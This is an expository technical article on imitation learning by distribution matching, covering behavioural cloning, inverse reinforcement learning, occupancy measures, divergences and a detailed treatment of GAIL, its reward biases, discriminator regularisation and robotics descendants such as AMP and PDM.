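# Learning from expert demonstrations by distribution matching: GAIL, RED and ValueDICE

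## What it means to match an expert's behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone or something performing it, without receiving a score for how well it does. Distribution matching is a family of imitation learning methods that train the program to encounter the same situations as the demonstrator and take the same actions in them, in the same proportions. GAIL (2016) and ValueDICE (2019) belong to this family, and RED (2019) belongs to it rather loosely. All three address shortcomings in two older approaches: copying the demonstrator's actions one at a time, and working out a reward that would explain them.

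### A driving task

Driving has been a favourite example since Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a small highway simulator in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so it must keep steering round them. The state is whatever affects what happens next, here the car's lane and the positions of nearby cars. An action is what the driver does in a state. The simulator has five actions: steering into any one of three lanes, or driving beside the road on its left or right. The dynamics determine how a state and an action lead to the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

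A reward is a number for each state or state-action pair, and the return is the total reward over an episode. The total is usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return, typically by trial and error.

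That search needs a reward, and nobody has a good one for driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could say how much weight each factor should get. They remark that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a program has to compute it from the positions of cars. Demonstrating how to drive is much easier than specifying the reward. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The expert is whoever or whatever produced it, and need not behave well. In one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, the expert was trying to hit as many cars as possible.

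### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Given N recorded pairs, it looks for the policy π that minimises

−(1/N) Σ log π(aₖ | sₖ),

which is to say the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The learner never has to drive during training, and this makes cloning cheap.

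Behavioural cloning can fail because a driver's actions determine what the driver sees next. The policy is trained on states from the expert's driving but tested on states from its own. Suppose it steers slightly too far left. The car is now somewhere the expert never was, the policy has no example of what to do there, and its next action is likely to be worse. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound, with a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

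Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not always help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. The cloned controller did not improve as they added laps by a human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed the expert recovering from a mistake. In their Super Mario Bros. experiment, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

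Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. The method requires an expert who stays available to label the learner's mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that DAgger is still a standard remedy in robotics. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) lists several causes of the first mistake, including scarce demonstrations, imperfect optimisation, a policy too simple to represent the expert, and incomplete observation of the state. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces, the error can grow faster than quadratically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes problems in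 which the learner's error is exponentially larger on its own trajectories than on the expert's. The size of this gap depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify a small disturbance.

Distribution matching is for users who have recordings of an expert but can no longer query the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) therefore presents one such method, GAIL, as the third foundational approach, after behavioural cloning and DAgger.

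### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best, or nearly so, and then trains a policy on that function by reinforcement learning. Because the reward scores whole trajectories and the learner practises in the environment, it learns that recovering from a mistake, such as drifting off the road, increases its total reward.

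Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w · φ(s). Their simulator had 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. Under this assumption the expected return of a policy is simply w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

is the policy's vector of feature expectations, its discounted total of each feature. If the learner's vector lies within ε of the expert's, then the two returns differ by at most ε, for every set of weights of length 1 or less. The true weights are among these, so nobody has to find out what they are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents apprenticeship learning in this way, as a matter of matching feature expectations rather than recovering the true reward.

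The algorithm starts with a list containing one random policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights for which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it trains a new policy to optimality on the reward with those weights and adds it to the list. Afterwards, a person picks a policy by inspection, or the algorithm mixes several so that their average vector is close to the expert's.

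From two minutes of driving per style, Abbeel and Ng obtained policies that recognisably reproduced five styles, including a considerate one and the car-hitting one. The match was only approximate. The car-hitting expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%, although their collision rates were close (12% and 13%). The reward weights made sense to a human reader, with collisions weighted positively in the car-hitting style and negatively in the considerate style. Abbeel and Ng noted, however, that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

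This method takes a lot of computation because every update of the weights requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and the driving experiment ran for 30 rounds. That is manageable in a simulator small enough to break into discrete states, but harder for a robot with dozens of joints. Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to remove this inner loop, and introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* to do so.

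Feature matching also leaves a choice open. Many policies share the same feature expectations, and many weights, including all zeros, make the same behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the choice among behaviours. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, they took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, since any other would contain preferences for which the data give no warrant. If the dynamics involve no chance, the result is

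P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z,

where f is the path's total of each feature and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths of equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more so. Take three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. This model gives each a third, where a model that assigns probabilities turning by turning gives the separate route a half and the others a quarter each. To fit the weights, one moves them in the direction of the expert's feature counts minus the counts that the model predicts. When the difference reaches zero the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over. The method also tolerates an inconsistent expert, since a poor path is merely improbable.

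Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road map of over 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance. Assuming the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best competing method that also learned from the drivers reached 77.7%. The gain over that method is small but statistically significant. The choice among weights remained open, because many settings generally lead to policies with the expert's feature counts (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

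### From features to shares of time

Matching an expert's features is useful only to the extent that the features capture the behaviour that matters. None of the highway simulator's 15 features records how often the car changes lane, so a policy that weaves could match a steady driver on all of them. Ho and Ermon argue more generally that equal scores do not imply equal behaviour unless the features can express a reward that explains the expert.

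The way out is to give every state-action pair a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The feature expectations then become, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, observed, a complete account of where the policy spends its time. This account is the occupancy measure:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

with the sum running over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1, so that each is a discounted share of time. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, the paper behind ValueDICE, include the factor. Syed and colleagues leave it out, as do Ho and Ermon, and their values are larger by 1/(1 − γ).

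A two-state example can be worked by hand. A car starts on road A. At every step it stays on A with probability p, and otherwise it turns off onto road B, from which there is no way back. Let γ = 0.9. The probability of still being on A after t steps is pᵗ, so the share of time on A is

0.1 × (1 + 0.9p + (0.9p)² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9p).

The share is 0.53 for p = 0.9 and 0.18 for p = 0.5. Broken down by action, the p = 0.9 policy spends 0.474 of its time on A and staying, 0.053 on A and turning off, and 0.474 on B (the total differs from 1 because of rounding). The example also shows how errors compound. A clone that stays with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 is off by only ten percentage points in a single state, but its share of time on A drops from 0.53 to 0.36.

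The calculation runs backwards as well. Divide the time spent on A and staying by all the time spent on A, 0.474/0.526, and the answer is 0.9, the policy's own probability. Syed and colleagues proved that this always works. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow constraints of the environment (the discounted time in a state must equal what starts there plus what arrives from elsewhere) is the occupancy measure of some policy, and

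π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′),

summed over all actions a′, recovers that policy. The correspondence between policies and occupancy measures is therefore one-to-one, with a reservation that matters later on: in a state that the policy never visits, the formula reads zero divided by zero, and the occupancy measure leaves the action there undetermined.

Because of this correspondence, a learner can try to match the expert's occupancy measure instead of the expert's separate decisions. The expected return of a policy is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward that depends on state and action. This holds whether the expert was maximising a reward, following a habit or acting badly. Ho and Ermon also proved that occupancy-measure matching and inverse reinforcement learning are dual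 forms of one optimisation problem.

Experiments support the view that cloning falls short because it does not match the expert's distribution of states. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning on high-dimensional simulated control tasks. They attributed most of inverse reinforcement learning's advantage to matching the distribution of states rather than the actions taken in each state.

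### Measuring the mismatch

An exact match is neither achievable in practice nor desirable. Two minutes in the highway simulator yield 1,200 samples, and in a large environment a record of that size omits nearly every state-action pair. A learner that matched the record exactly would have to avoid all the missing pairs, including sensible ones. Practical methods therefore reduce a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Write E(x) for the expert's occupancy of a state-action pair x and L(x) for the learner's. Three divergences recur in this literature. The last column of the table gives their values, in natural logarithms, for an expert who stays on road A with probability 0.9 and a learner that stays with probability 0.5.

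| Divergence | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback-Leibler, KL(E ‖ L) | Σ E(x) log [E(x) / L(x)] | 0.49 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler, KL(L ‖ E) | Σ L(x) log [L(x) / E(x)] | 0.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(E ‖ M) + ½ KL(L ‖ M), where M = ½(E + L) | 0.10 |

The values are not comparable with one another; what counts is which mistakes make each of them large. Forward KL averages over the expert's pairs. It becomes infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does, and it has no separate penalty for the learner's strange excursions. Reverse KL averages over the learner's pairs, and becomes infinite if the learner goes anywhere the expert never goes, while omitting part of the expert's repertoire costs comparatively little. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average M, treats them alike and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. (Some papers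 drop the two halves, which doubles it.)

Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, illustrate the difference between forward and reverse KL with a tree in the road. The expert passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The learner's policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, so it has only one peak. Minimising forward KL centres that peak between the two paths, and the learner drives into the tree. Minimising reverse KL puts the peak on one side. In their experiments, Jensen-Shannon divergence also led to unsafe averaging. They also show that behavioural cloning minimises forward KL between whole trajectories. This divergence is averaged over the expert's trajectories, so it hardly depends on what the learner does after leaving them, which fits behavioural cloning's record.

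The policy risks hitting the tree only because it is too simple to represent the expert. A policy able to go left or right at random could bring all three divergences to zero. But Gaussian policies are common, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives this as a reason many researchers prefer reverse KL for imitation.

### A policy or a reward

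The three methods differ in what they match and in how they use a reward. GAIL trains a discriminator, a classifier that tells the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the policy for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In the ideal case, this reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) proposes RED, which estimates the support of the expert's behaviour, meaning the set of pairs that the expert visits at all, and turns the estimate into a reward that stays fixed throughout training. ValueDICE rewrites the reverse KL divergence so that it can be estimated from recorded data, and learns a policy from it with no explicit reward. RED matches the expert least strictly because its reward for staying on the support does not require the policy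 to visit pairs in the same proportions as the expert, and Wang and colleagues do not claim an exact match.

The choice of method depends first on whether the user wants a policy or a reward. Abbeel and Ng began from the reward, which reinforcement learning researchers traditionally regard as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Ho and Ermon replied, in effect, that researchers mostly judge inverse reinforcement learning by how well the resulting policy acts, and that if action is the aim, learning a reward first is an indirect approach that takes extra computation. They are right for someone who wants a robot to keep doing the demonstrated task in the same surroundings.

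Matching an expert's behaviour does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function. When GAIL succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert and outputs one half everywhere. *f-IRL* (2020) concludes from this that GAIL and its close relatives match the expert without recovering a reward function. ValueDICE produces no explicit reward. RED produces a reusable function, but it measures resemblance to the demonstrations, which is different from what the expert was trying to achieve.

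In the taxi study, a policy would not have been enough because each trip had its own destination. A rule for getting to the airport did not help with a trip downtown, but learned costs for turns and types of road applied to both. To learn these costs, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that drivers weigh time, turns and road types the same way wherever they are going, an assumption that copying the routes would not have required.

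## Training a policy against a discriminator: GAIL

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between training two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and this estimate determines the policy's reward. GAIL is based on a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning that explains where the reward comes from and why it fades as training succeeds.

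### From a reward to a distance

Ho and Ermon asked which policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning and then training on the reward it finds. They allowed any function of state and action as a reward, and added two terms to the problem. The entropy H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, totalled over time with discounting. The regulariser ψ(r) is a charge on the reward function r, which keeps such a large family of functions from overfitting a small set of demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning then picks the r that maximises

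(expert's return under r) − max over π of [π's return under r + H(π)] − ψ(r).

Ho and Ermon write this with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They proved that training a policy on the resulting reward gives the same policy as minimising

Dψ(L, E) − H(π), where Dψ(L, E) = max over r of [Σ (E(x) − L(x)) r(x) − ψ(r)].

E and L are again the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, here without the factor 1 − γ. The sum is the expert's expected discounted return minus the learner's under the reward r, so Dψ is the maximum, over all rewards, of this difference minus the penalty on r. The reward now serves only to measure how far apart the two occupancy measures are.

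The proof is easiest to follow when ψ is constant. Take all the occupancy measures that some policy could produce, and look for the one with the greatest entropy subject to L(x) = E(x) for every pair x. The standard treatment of such a problem, Lagrangian duality, attaches a price r(x) to each constraint and solves

min over r, max over L of [H(L) + Σ r(x) (L(x) − E(x))].

The minimisation raises r(x) where the learner visits x too rarely and lowers it where the learner visits x too often. With its sign flipped, this expression is the inverse reinforcement learning problem above, so the reward is the dual variable for the matching constraints. Because the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set and the entropy is strictly concave, maximising entropy plus expected reward under the learned reward has the same unique solution as the constrained problem. A policy trained on that reward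 therefore satisfies the constraints and matches the expert exactly. The proof for other regularisers is similar. The expression has a saddle point, and the policy there is the one we get either by learning a reward and training on it or by solving the matching problem directly.

Older algorithms such as that of Ziebart and colleagues also fit this description, because in each round they find the best policy for a fixed reward function and then adjust that function.

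The entropy term also affects what the learned rewards mean. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the expert takes the first 80% of the time. A learner that maximises reward plus entropy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(reward), so the rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour are log 0.8 and log 0.2, up to a shared constant. Without the entropy term, an 80/20 mixture is optimal only if both actions have the same reward, so the rewards don't reflect the expert's preference. Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out in eight of their nine tasks.

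### From exact matching to Jensen-Shannon divergence

A constant regulariser is useless in practice. It requires the policy to match a finite set of demonstrations exactly, which is undesirable for the reasons given earlier, and it imposes one constraint for each state-action pair, far too many for a policy network to satisfy. At the other extreme, a regulariser can allow only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, which gives the method of Abbeel and Ng. This approach scales to large problems, but the policies imitate the expert poorly if the features are wrong. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both of the feature-based methods that Ho and Ermon tested did worse than choosing actions at random.

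GAIL's regulariser lies between the two. It allows any reward that is positive everywhere, and charges the average, over the expert's pairs, of

r − log(1 − exp(−r)).

This charge becomes enormous as r approaches zero, so a reward function is affordable only if it gives the expert's pairs a clearly positive value. Now write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. In the definition of Dψ, the expert's reward cancels against the first part of the charge, leaving

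max over D of [Σ E(x) log D(x) + Σ L(x) log(1 − D(x))].

This is the ordinary training objective of a classifier that should output 1 for the expert's pairs and 0 for the learner's. The discriminator and the reward function are thus one object in two notations. For each pair the best output is

D(x) = E(x) / (E(x) + L(x)),

and substituting it back gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2 (for occupancy measures that sum to 1). Minimising over the policy therefore brings the learner's occupancy measure closer to the expert's in Jensen-Shannon divergence. Readers of the original paper should note that its discriminator has the opposite sign, with outputs near 1 for the learner. Its policy minimises the cost log D, which is the same thing as maximising −log(1 − D) when outputs near 1 mean "expert".

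### The training loop

Training starts from the recorded demonstrations and two randomly initialised networks, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator by a gradient step that raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the new ones.
3. Give each new pair the reward −log(1 − D).
4. For each new pair, add up the discounted rewards from that point on, and make actions with higher totals more probable.

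Because step 4 counts later rewards, the learner is rewarded for recovering from its mistakes, as it is in inverse reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for step 4, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The design follows generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns to fool a discriminator by following the discriminator's gradient directly. A policy can't do this because its actions pass through an environment whose dynamics are unknown, so GAIL turns the discriminator's output into a reward.

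In the two-action problem, the expert chooses 80/20 and the learner starts at 50/50. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for the first action and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for the second, so GAIL's rewards are 0.96 and 0.34. A common alternative is the log-ratio reward, log D − log(1 − D), which for the best discriminator equals the logarithm of the density ratio E(x)/L(x). This reward is log 1.6 = 0.47 for the first action and log 0.4 = −0.92 for the second. Both reward functions favour the first action, so the update shifts the policy towards it.

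If the learner moves to 60/40, the retrained discriminator outputs 0.571 and 0.333, and the log-ratio rewards shrink to 0.29 and −0.69. If the learner overshoots to 90/10, the rewards change sign, to −0.12 and 0.69, and push it back. At 80/20 the discriminator outputs one half for both actions, so both rewards are zero. A learner that fully optimised the first reward would have taken the first action every time, so the policy has to move in small steps, with the discriminator retrained as it changes.

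### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run (376 state readings and 17 controls). They trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true reward. In the table, 100% is the expert's score and 0% is the score of a policy that acts at random.

| Task | Demonstrated trajectories | Environment steps in training | GAIL's score with the fewest demonstrations |
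|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Acrobot, Mountain Car | 1 to 10 | 1.5 million | 97–100% |
| Reacher | 4 to 18 | 10 million | below 0% |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 4 to 25 | 25 million | 73–101% |
| Humanoid | 80 to 240 | 75 million | 107% |

Each trajectory held only about 50 state-action pairs, so four trajectories provide about 200 examples. GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. It took roughly as many steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. This is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot could hardly take 25 million steps.

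The original GAIL experiments used deliberately sparse demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) say that the procedure kept every 20th time step to make imitation harder, and that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full trajectories. The original results therefore make a strong case for GAIL mainly when data are scarce. The exception was Reacher, a task in which an arm moves its tip to a target. Cloning outperformed GAIL there even with scarce data, and an entropy bonus improved GAIL only slightly.

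### Which divergence to minimise

The form of the reward determines which divergence the learner minimizes. GAIL's −log(1 − D) corresponds to Jensen-Shannon divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that the log-ratio reward corresponds to reverse KL. This reward comes from AIRL, an adversarial method meant to recover reusable rewards. In the two-action problem, the 50/50 learner's average log-ratio reward is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92 = −0.22, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, 0.22.

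The choice of divergence matters most when the policy is too simple to represent the expert, as with the tree in the road. Ke and colleagues also tested a smaller problem, in which the expert chooses equally between actions a and b and never takes c. The learner must either commit to one action or use a mixture that sometimes takes c. Committing to a gives the lowest reverse KL, while the mixture gives the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence. When they instead trained an adjustable policy by gradient steps, the Jensen-Shannon version took c 22% of the time. The reverse KL version was only modestly safer, choosing one of the expert's actions 77% of the time and c 17% of the time. Surprisingly, the policies trained on reverse KL also tended to end with a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence than those trained to minimise it, so how easily an objective can be optimised may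 matter more than which objective is used.

The direction of the KL divergence made little difference on simulated walking and running. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a forward KL variant, FAIRL, with the reward −h exp(h), where h is the log-ratio. With tuning, either FAIRL or the AIRL reward could perform better, although none of their experts had several distinct ways of doing the task. In the two-action problem, FAIRL's reward is −0.75 for the action the expert prefers and 0.37 for the other, so a policy step with the discriminator held fixed moves the learner away from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the learner covers the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. In a much larger comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found FAIRL far worse than the alternatives. They suspected that the exponential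 was the cause, because it can produce very large rewards.

The log-ratio reward is a sensible default for a policy that cannot represent all of the expert's behavior. It also distinguishes more clearly between very poor actions. When D falls from 0.01 to 0.001, GAIL's reward falls from about 0.01 to about 0.001, a difference easily lost in noise, while the log-ratio reward falls from −4.6 to −6.9.

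### Rewards that favour staying alive

All of these correspondences assume that every episode has the same length, but in many tasks the length varies. A walking robot's episode ends when the robot falls, and a reaching task ends at the target. The learner implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward matters. The table shows three rewards for the 50/50 learner, and their common value once the learner has matched the expert.

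| Reward | First action | Second action | After matching | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | always positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | either |
| log D | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 | always negative |

An always-positive reward encourages the learner to prolong the episode, since each extra step adds to the total, while an always-negative reward encourages it to end the episode early. The log-ratio reward can also encourage early endings, because the discriminator easily tells an untrained policy from the expert and so gives it mostly negative rewards.

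Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated the first effect by fixing the discriminator's output at one half, so that every step received a reward of 0.69 whatever the learner did. They used this reward to train a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The policy reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. Four of GAIL's nine original tasks are walking or hopping tasks of this kind, so some of its success on them may have come from the sign of the reward.

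The same bias does harm when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. If the discriminator is trained on these two paths, the reward is 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the step to the goal and zero for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct path and 2.44 for the detour, so the learner gets more reward by looping near the expert's path than by following it.

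Their remedy is to keep the episode going. They add an absorbing state, a special state that the learner enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and append it to the demonstrations as well. An extra input tells the discriminator when it is looking at this state, and it learns a reward for it like any other. The return from the final step T is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

An uninformed discriminator now gives a reward of 0.69 per step both before and after the episode ends, so staying alive brings no advantage. If the expert ends its episodes early, the discriminator rates the absorbing state as expert-like, which makes it worth reaching. In practice, the learner estimates the absorbing state's value step by step, because calculating it from the formula made training less stable. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, reaching for a block and pushing one block next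 to another, training with GAIL's reward on 600 human demonstrations failed completely without absorbing states, but with them the arm quickly learned both tasks.

Orsini and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis on a larger scale. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) was by far the best reward in tasks whose episodes vary in length, and adding absorbing states removed its advantage. However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that absorbing states turn a task of finite length into an endless one and require extra code around the environment. Using GAIL on a task that can end early therefore requires either adding absorbing states or checking that the reward's bias suits the task.

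### Reusing old experience

The original GAIL is on-policy, so it discards its experience after each update. The second half of Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) reduces this waste by storing every step the learner takes in a replay buffer and training the policy on random samples from it with an off-policy algorithm. DAC recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator each time it draws a sample, because an old reward would come from a discriminator trained against an earlier policy.

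The discriminator trains on the same buffer, which changes the objective to comparing the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far instead of the current one. Weighting each sample by how much more likely it is under the current policy than in the buffer would correct for this in principle. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and make the updates noisy, and found that the algorithm worked well without them. DAC cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten on average. Orsini and colleagues also found that off-policy algorithms needed far fewer steps. Practice has therefore moved away from the exact objective for which Ho and Ermon proved their result.

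### Keeping the discriminator from winning

A discriminator with few demonstrations can memorise them. It then outputs nearly 1 for the recorded pairs and nearly 0 for everything the learner does, so the policy's reward doesn't distinguish better behaviour from worse. Several techniques limit this memorisation. A gradient penalty discourages outputs that change steeply between nearby inputs. Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay shrinks the network's weights; both are standard in supervised learning.

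To find out which of these and other choices matter, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 settings. The tasks covered five simulated walking and running robots and a five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, again thinned to every 20th step. The score was the learner's true return averaged over training, so faster learning also raised the score.

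Spectral normalisation did best overall, but gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were close behind. On the four easiest robots, no regulariser was needed. Without one, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, between 100 and 300 times lower than for the policy, so training the discriminator slowly can itself act as a regulariser. The discriminator needed only one hidden layer. Input scaling often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. Orsini and colleagues found very little gain from starting with a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had expected to speed up learning significantly. Updates based on the untrained discriminator and value network soon made the cloned policy worse.

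Orsini and colleagues chose the best settings using the true reward, which is not available to someone who has only demonstrations. The settings that work across many tasks are therefore more useful than the best score on any one task.

### Human demonstrations are different

Most experiments of this kind use synthetic demonstrations, generated by another trained policy. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also had human demonstrations, and several of their conclusions reversed when they used them. The log-ratio reward was best with synthetic demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) was better with human ones. Including actions as well as states in the discriminator's input generally helped with synthetic demonstrations and hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also required smaller discriminators and more regularisation, which suggests that a person's idiosyncrasies are easier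 to memorise.

One plausible reason is that a person may pause to think, so the most common action in a given state is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. Another is that the people in these recordings decided when they had finished, sometimes after more than 200 steps, while the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200. An exact match was probably impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that Jensen-Shannon divergence handles this better because it is bounded, unlike reverse KL.

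Scoring may explain some of the difference. The door task gives its highest reward for a fully open door, and the human demonstrators may have been satisfied with slightly less. Some of the hammer demonstrations probably failed. Two tasks are too few to settle which reward suits human data, but they show that a ranking of methods on synthetic experts may not hold for human demonstrators.

### Signs of failure

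The learner's average reward is a poor guide to progress because the reward function changes throughout training, and even a perfect learner's log-ratio reward averages zero. Plotting the discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D), separately for expert and learner samples is more informative. If the two curves converge near zero, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the samples, and its average loss rises towards log 2, about 0.69. If the curves stay far apart and the loss remains low, the discriminator has saturated and the policy is learning from nearly identical rewards.

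The discriminator's curves for the expert and the learner can meet even when the learner has failed, because a discriminator that is untrained or too heavily regularized also outputs one half everywhere. The curves can also mislead when two policies are trained together, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *PDM*. Their first policy normally tracked a recorded human motion, and the second learned to match the first. When the first was rewarded only for matching the second, the discriminator's reward stayed at about 0.69, the value for a perfect match, but both policies failed at the task because they resembled each other and not the human. It is therefore still necessary to watch the learner or measure its success directly. Episodes much longer or shorter than the demonstrations are another warning sign, usually of a biased reward.

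The discriminator also gives the policy little useful signal when the demonstrations are weak. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial method more elaborate than GAIL on a simulated walker. It did well with good demonstrations, but with a near-novice expert whose return was 265, it reached only 99, less than methods that simply copied the data. They concluded that the learned reward was essentially uninformative. They also tested plain GAIL as a baseline on a task where a robot hand rotates an object. Its success rate fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5 when they made the starting and goal positions slightly more variable than in the demonstrations.

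### Use in robotics

GAIL now serves mostly as a baseline in research, but newer methods still use its central idea. Wan and colleagues replace the simple discriminator with a generative model that also generates suggested actions for the learner. *SD2AIL* (2025) adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model, the kind of model used to generate images, and replays the most valuable ones more often.

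Legged robots are a prominent application of this approach. Adversarial motion priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL, trains the discriminator on short stretches of recorded motion and adds its output to an ordinary task reward. For example, the task reward might be for walking at a certain speed, while the discriminator's output rewards a humanlike gait. Demonstrations play a more limited role here than Ho and Ermon had in mind, since engineers write the goal by hand and the policy learns only the style from recorded motion.

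AMP relies on human motion that engineers have transferred to a robot of different proportions, and the result may include sliding feet, feet that sink into the floor, or movements beyond the motors' strength. A discriminator can recognise the recordings by these flaws alone, so it saturates early, and no real robot could match that motion. PDM, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the recordings with the behaviour of a simulated robot. One policy learns to follow the human motion as closely as physics permits, and a second policy, which learns the task, uses the first one's attempts as expert samples. Both train at the same time, and only the second runs on the real robot.

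In simulation, PDM had the smallest gap between the logits on all 12 motions that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it followed the reference more accurately than AMP on only 7. The benefit was largest for cartwheels and kicks, where the transferred recordings were least realistic, and small for walking and running. Without randomness in the expert's actions, the discriminator saturated much as it does in AMP. A moderate amount of randomness gave the most accurate imitation, and with too much the expert could no longer perform the motion.

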